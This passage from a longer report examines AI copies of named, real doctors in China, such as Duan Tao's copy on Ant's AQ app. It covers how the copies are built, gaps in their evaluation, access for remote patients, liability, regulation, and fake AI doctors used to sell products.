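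Register and colleagues expect large companies to build most digital life models unless somebody organises an alternative, and they think this route carries the most serious ethical risks. They suggest starting with careers and education, where the data are better and the risks easier to manage. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend showing a simulated future self for every option by default. That would help, but someone still has to choose the options, and in their experiment one person in five chose the option that the model had added. In a clinic, the added option might be a company's new drug. Doctors with no stake in the treatments could write the list, and the hospital could record which selves each patient met and in what order.

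## AI copies of named doctors

A doctor copy is an AI system that companies present to patients as a version of a named, real doctor. It is easier to check than Owen's future self because the doctor is alive, agreed to the copy and can read its answers. The patient is in a weaker position, since she may mistake a language model's answer for an expert's opinion.

### Duan Tao and his copy

Duan Tao heads obstetrics and gynaecology at Shanghai East Hospital and has more than ten million followers on social media. His AI copy runs on AQ (Afu in Chinese), a health app from Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay. AFP's *China's overstretched healthcare looks to AI boom* reports that Duan chose the training material himself. He used textbooks, clinical case studies and, to capture his tone, his own posts. He had doubts at first because he values his reputation.

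One woman asked the copy many of her questions throughout her first pregnancy. She and her husband used it as a mediator when they disagreed, for instance about cooking with wine. Since the birth she has asked copies of paediatricians about rashes, partly because she worries that her baby would catch something at a hospital.

Duan wants the copy to take over questions like these. Qian (2025), in *Ant Afu Has Become China's Top AI Health Management App*, quotes his estimate that about 70% of patients' questions are basic and often repetitive. Men made up 24% of the copy's users, which pleases him because husbands can't attend antenatal appointments. The copy can't prescribe, and Ant says it is no substitute for treatment. According to *医生有了AI分身，看病会不一样吗* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, the app's copies of famous doctors offer only health education and advice,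 and leave diagnosis and treatment to people.

The figure usually given for the copy's popularity is 160,000, but it isn't clear whether this counts consultations or patients. In December 2025, Qian reported 160,000 consultations. A few months later, AFP reported 160,000 patients within half a year, and Economic Daily still gave 160,000 people in November 2026. Over that time, the number of doctors with copies on AQ rose from about 500 to more than 2,000, so at least one of these reports is probably wrong or out of date.

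### What the companies claim and what they have measured

Zhongshan Hospital, also in Shanghai, makes larger claims. In *AI Is Reshaping Patient Care at Shanghai's Top Hospitals* (Qian, 2025), its former president, Fan Jia, said that "digital twin doctors" were becoming vital members of its medical teams. Two of them are Dr Xiao Ge, a copy of the cardiologist Ge Junbo, and Dr Xiao Bai, a copy of the lung specialist Bai Chunxue. Fan said that the copies can stand in for the real doctors in consultations, patient education and professional training, and can also simulate how a disease will progress and predict the effect of treatment. He gave no results to support this. Forecasting a disease takes a good model of the patient's body, which a model of how a cardiologist answers questions doesn't provide.

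Ping An Good Doctor, an online health service founded by the insurer Ping An, has avatars, called Xin Yi, of real physicians. *China's AI-Enabled Consumer Health Ecosystems* (Athni, 2026) lists them alongside an AI triage system that deals with patients before a human doctor does. The service has more than 400 million registered users, but that figure covers the whole platform and doesn't measure the quality of the avatars' advice.

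A basic test would be to put the same 200 questions to Duan and to his copy, without showing him the copy's answers, and ask other obstetricians to judge the disagreements. The companies and hospitals publicise how many people use their copies, but they have apparently not published such a comparison.

Nearly 200 doctors have built AI copies of themselves at Zijing AI Hospital, a project of Tsinghua University in Beijing, during trials at nine institutions. Qiao Yuchen, chief product officer of the company behind it, told Economic Daily that the team tracks how often doctors adopt a copy's suggestions and how much they edit them. Qiao said the copies did well in internal tests after training on several hundred cases, but gave no figures and said the team still needs large-scale clinical data. This method also favors the copies, because doctors read a copy's draft before they edit it and the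 draft can sway them. Radiologists in the mammogram experiment often went along with wrong suggestions, and busy doctors may do the same with their own copies.

As with patient models, the test should also include the underlying model without the personal material. If that model agreed with Duan on 88% of questions and his copy agreed on 89%, the personal material would be adding almost nothing to the advice. This is quite possible for routine questions, on which competent obstetricians mostly agree. To justify using his name, the copy would have to match Duan better than the underlying model does on contested questions, such as when to induce labour, where a patient might have good reason to want his opinion in particular.

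### The case for access

The defenders' best argument is that AI copies help patients who live far from a doctor. Fan Haining, a liver surgeon who runs Qinghai University's affiliated hospital on the Tibetan plateau, told Economic Daily that some herders ride a motorbike for more than ten hours in winter to see him. With a copy, they can ask a small question from home. More than 55% of AQ's users live in third-tier cities or smaller places, according to Ant. *In China's healthcare gap, an AI doctor steps in* (Wei, 2026) describes one of them, a 65-year-old factory worker in rural Hubei who lived hours from the nearest city hospital. When her smartwatch showed slightly raised blood pressure, the app reminded her to watch her salt and suggested when to see a real doctor.

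People like these often have no other realistic way to get advice, so the software can be useful without being as good as Duan. But the woman in Hubei seems to have used AQ's general AI doctor, which isn't a copy of anyone. Her story is a reason to offer a health chatbot, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot should have a famous doctor's face.

Using a named doctor's face may help if people are more willing to ask questions and follow sensible advice when they have heard of the doctor. It may also make them stop checking the answers. A 65-year-old volunteer at a Shanghai health centre told AFP that she and her friends used to compare AQ's answers with what their doctors said, but she did not describe still doing so. An expert's usual advice also doesn't always suit patients elsewhere. "Come in for a scan today" is good advice in Shanghai, but on the plateau it could mean ten hours on a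 motorbike in the snow.

Ant also offers versions in which a human doctor backs up the software. Xinhua's *AI drives digital transformation in China's primary care* (2026) reports that its "AI agent plus human doctor" service runs in more than 40 cities and had served over 5 million residents by mid-August. *Ant upgrades AQ for Doctor in China health platform* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that users in 16 specialties can ask a physician to confirm the AI's answer. This keeps most of the benefit for remote patients and adds a physician who has read the question, though that physician doesn't have to be the doctor whose picture the user sees.

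### Whose judgment the patient gets

Peking University has described how Ant built one of its first copies, of the vascular surgeon Zhang Tao, in 2024. It started with Bailing, Ant's own general language model, and added three layers of data:

1. medical literature, clinical guidelines and teaching material on vascular surgery;
2. a personal knowledge base of medical records and consultation dialogues that Zhang supplied;
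3. fine-tuning on the corrections that Zhang's team made to the model's answers.

The copy can read its replies aloud in Zhang's voice and hand a patient over to the real Zhang with a summary of the conversation.

Only the second and third layers come from Zhang. If his records cover a question, the answer may well reflect how he practises. If they don't, the answer comes from the textbooks or from Bailing, and the patient hears the same voice either way. The P4 would have the same problem with a patient who never wrote about feeding tubes, but the family would at least know that the answer was a prediction.

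Miranda Qianyu Wang (2026), in *The ethics of Ant Afu*, thinks the design makes it easy to mistake the copies for real doctors. The copies on AQ show the doctor's photograph and can hold a simulated phone call in the doctor's voice. She doubts that a legal disclaimer can outweigh the experience of "seeing a doctor", especially where real ones are scarce. She points out that an app without advertisements still has to choose which pharmacy, insurer or hospital to suggest, and that Ant or its affiliate Alibaba owns some of them. Ant's vice president Zhang Junjie has said that commercial factors won't affect how the app ranks doctors, according to Yicai's *Chinese Fintech Giant Ant Launches AI Health Assistant*. But users can't easily tell why the app makes a particular suggestion, and they may well think it comes from the doctor.

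Duan's posts are already public, so as a partial remedy, the copy could link each answer to the post behind it and mark everything else as general medical information. The couple arguing over cooking wine could then see whether Duan had ever written about it. The same remedy would be awkward for patient models.

### Errors in a doctor's name

Duan can choose the sources for his copy, try it out, and withdraw it if it embarrasses him. The other people in these cases lack these powers. S can't correct a model of herself, and a body donor has to approve a chatbot before hearing most of what it will tell students.

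No doctor can closely supervise a popular AI copy. Mao Hongjing, a sleep specialist in Hangzhou, told Economic Daily that he used to see at most 10,000 patients a year and that his copy had served 3.68 million people in one year, or about 10,000 a day. If, for illustration, each person got one answer and one answer in 1,000 was dangerous, Mao would find a dangerous one about every 20 days by reading 50 random conversations every evening. By then, the copy would have given about 200 dangerous answers.

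Now suppose that a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant tells an obstetrician's copy that she has a bad headache, and the copy suggests rest. Headache can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, and she should have gone to hospital. The mistake could have started in several places:

| What went wrong | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The doctor's own material was wrong or out of date | The doctor |
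| The program found the right material and garbled it | The company |
| The material didn't cover headaches, so the model improvised | The company, by making the copy refer such questions to a person |
| The woman didn't mention her swollen hands and the copy didn't ask | The company, and the doctor who tested the copy |

She will probably blame the obstetrician, whose name is the only one she knows. To find out who was at fault, somebody would need a record of the conversation, the model version and the passages the model used.

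China has no specific rules on liability for AI medical advice, so courts apply the ordinary principle of fault, according to You Yunting, a Shanghai lawyer quoted by Lü, Lin and Chen (2026) in *患者自带AI诊断进诊室，医生为何先叹气*. If a hospital relies on AI and harms a patient, the hospital is liable first and can then seek compensation from its staff or the supplier. If someone consults an AI directly, a court would look at how dangerous the question was and whether the company gave proper warnings and took reasonable precautions. The lawyer's account doesn't cover a doctor whose name and face are on the software but who never saw the patient.

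Zhongshan's vice president, Qian Juying, insists that doctors still bear legal responsibility for medical practice. That is reassuring when a doctor reads the copy's draft before it reaches the patient. When nobody does, either the doctor must answer for thousands of conversations or no one is medically responsible for them. In *When the Algorithm Starts Seeing the Patient First*, Ruby Wang (2026) makes a related point about AI platforms in general, that the doctor may carry responsibility while the platform, the developer and the hospital control the system. It seems fair to hold doctors responsible for the material they chose and the faults they knew about, and the company for the rest. Their contract should state this, and patients should be able to read that part.

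A copy can also stray outside its doctor's field. Chinese doctors register for a particular scope of practice, and an obstetrician who gets a question about chest pain will normally send the patient to a colleague. The language model behind the copy can generate answers about every branch of medicine, and will do so unless the company stops it. The risk grows with the doctor's fame, because patients may assume that a famous surgeon is also right about diets.

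An AI copy can also become outdated when the doctor changes his mind. If Duan drops a recommendation after a new trial, he can delete the old post from a searchable collection, but anything the model learned from it through fine-tuning may remain until the company retrains the model. Ten years of posts with the old advice may also outweigh one post with the new advice. A sensible contract would require the doctor to review the material every year, with the copy suspended if he didn't.

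A doctor can't correct his AI copy after he dies, and in practice he may not be able to after he retires. A dead doctor's copy could keep answering in his familiar voice while medicine changed, and nobody would have the standing to correct it in his name. China's Civil Code lets close relatives sue over misuse of a dead person's name, likeness or reputation, but they can't judge whether the copy's advice about blood thinners is still right. The simplest rule would be for the copy to stop giving advice when the doctor stops practising, though a hospital could still keep his recorded lectures.

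### Rules on software presented as a doctor

China's 2022 rules on online care require doctors who treat patients to verify their own identity, and forbid AI software to impersonate or replace them. The rules also ban prescriptions generated automatically by AI. AI copies of doctors are therefore lawful only if they don't diagnose or treat anyone, which explains why Ant repeatedly describes its service as health advice. Fan's claim that Zhongshan's copies can complete consultations on a doctor's behalf seems to conflict with the rules unless a doctor takes part.

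The distinction between advice and diagnosis is becoming even less clear. In November 2026 Ant added live video to AQ. Yicai's *Ant's AI Health Management App to Offer Medical Suggestions via Videos* (2026) describes a reporter showing the app a skin problem while it prompted them for more details. A patient could reasonably think this was an examination.

Two newer sets of Chinese rules deal directly with imitation. One, in force since 15 July 2026, covers AI that simulates a human personality and prohibits emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions (Guo, 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*). It targets services that offer ongoing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), so a copy that answers questions about rashes probably falls outside it. However, Ant's marketing of AQ as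 an "AI Health Friend" weakens that argument.

The other, a draft on "digital virtual humans" that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in April 2026, fits doctor copies better. Mondaq summarises its main terms: prominent labels, consent for the use of a real person's face or voice, a ban on false promotion, and fines of up to 200,000 yuan. The draft would also require separate consent to use sensitive personal data to build the model, and deletion if the person withdrew consent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026). The regulator had apparently not issued a final version by December 2026. These terms protect the doctor well. The patient mainly gets the label, which shows that she is talking to software but not how much of the advice is the doctor's.

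The US rules on medical software that would govern a preference predictor may also apply to doctor copies, and some states have added laws on AI presented as a clinician. Since January 2026, California has barred AI systems from using wording, in their advertising or operation, that implies a licensed person is providing the care or advice. The state's licensing boards enforce this, and each use counts as a separate violation. An unlabelled copy with "Dr" before its name would almost certainly break the law, but a clearly labelled one might not, since the company could argue that nobody would mistake it for the doctor. Another California law requires hospitals and clinics to label AI-written messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message.

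Illinois bars companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada forbids AI providers from presenting their systems as able to provide professional mental health care. In either state, even an accurate copy of a consenting psychiatrist could be illegal if it treated patients by itself.

### Doctors who never agreed, and doctors who never existed

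Duan gave his permission, but sellers of health products sometimes copy doctors without asking. The People's Daily app's *“AI假医生”带货，这病得治* (2026) describes a fake Zhang Wenhong selling protein bars and a fake Zhang Boli promoting skin-whitening products. Zhang Wenhong is an infectious disease specialist known to many Chinese people from the Covid-19 pandemic, and Zhang Boli is another famous doctor. Some sellers now use AI to generate a fictional doctor instead, with a white coat and a consulting room. Workers' Daily's *AI医生何来“亲测”？* (2026) adds that such a video costs a few yuan and can reach hundreds of thousands of viewers, and that some tools remove the AI watermark. Many of these fictional doctors claim to have tried the product themselves.

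China already prohibits most of this. Its advertising law bans endorsements of medicines, treatments and medical devices in advertisements, and Workers' Daily notes that even real doctors may not let commercial advertisements use their image. Since February 2026, live-streamed sales with an AI-generated presenter must carry a continuous notice. Both newspapers stress that a label doesn't excuse the seller. These rules are hard to enforce because when a platform deletes an account, the seller soon returns with a new face.

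AI copies of real doctors and invented AI doctors need different remedies. Zhang Wenhong can complain that someone has used his face without permission, and China's Civil Code protects his name, image and reputation. An invented doctor has no real person behind it to complain, so regulators, platforms and cheated customers have to act.

Authorised copies may make fakes more convincing, since a patient who has talked to a famous obstetrician's copy on her phone has less reason to be surprised when another famous doctor appears there. Companies could help patients spot fakes by publishing a list of every authorised copy and where it runs. In China, viewers can also distrust any advertisement in which a doctor recommends a pill, because the rules forbid this even when the doctor is real.
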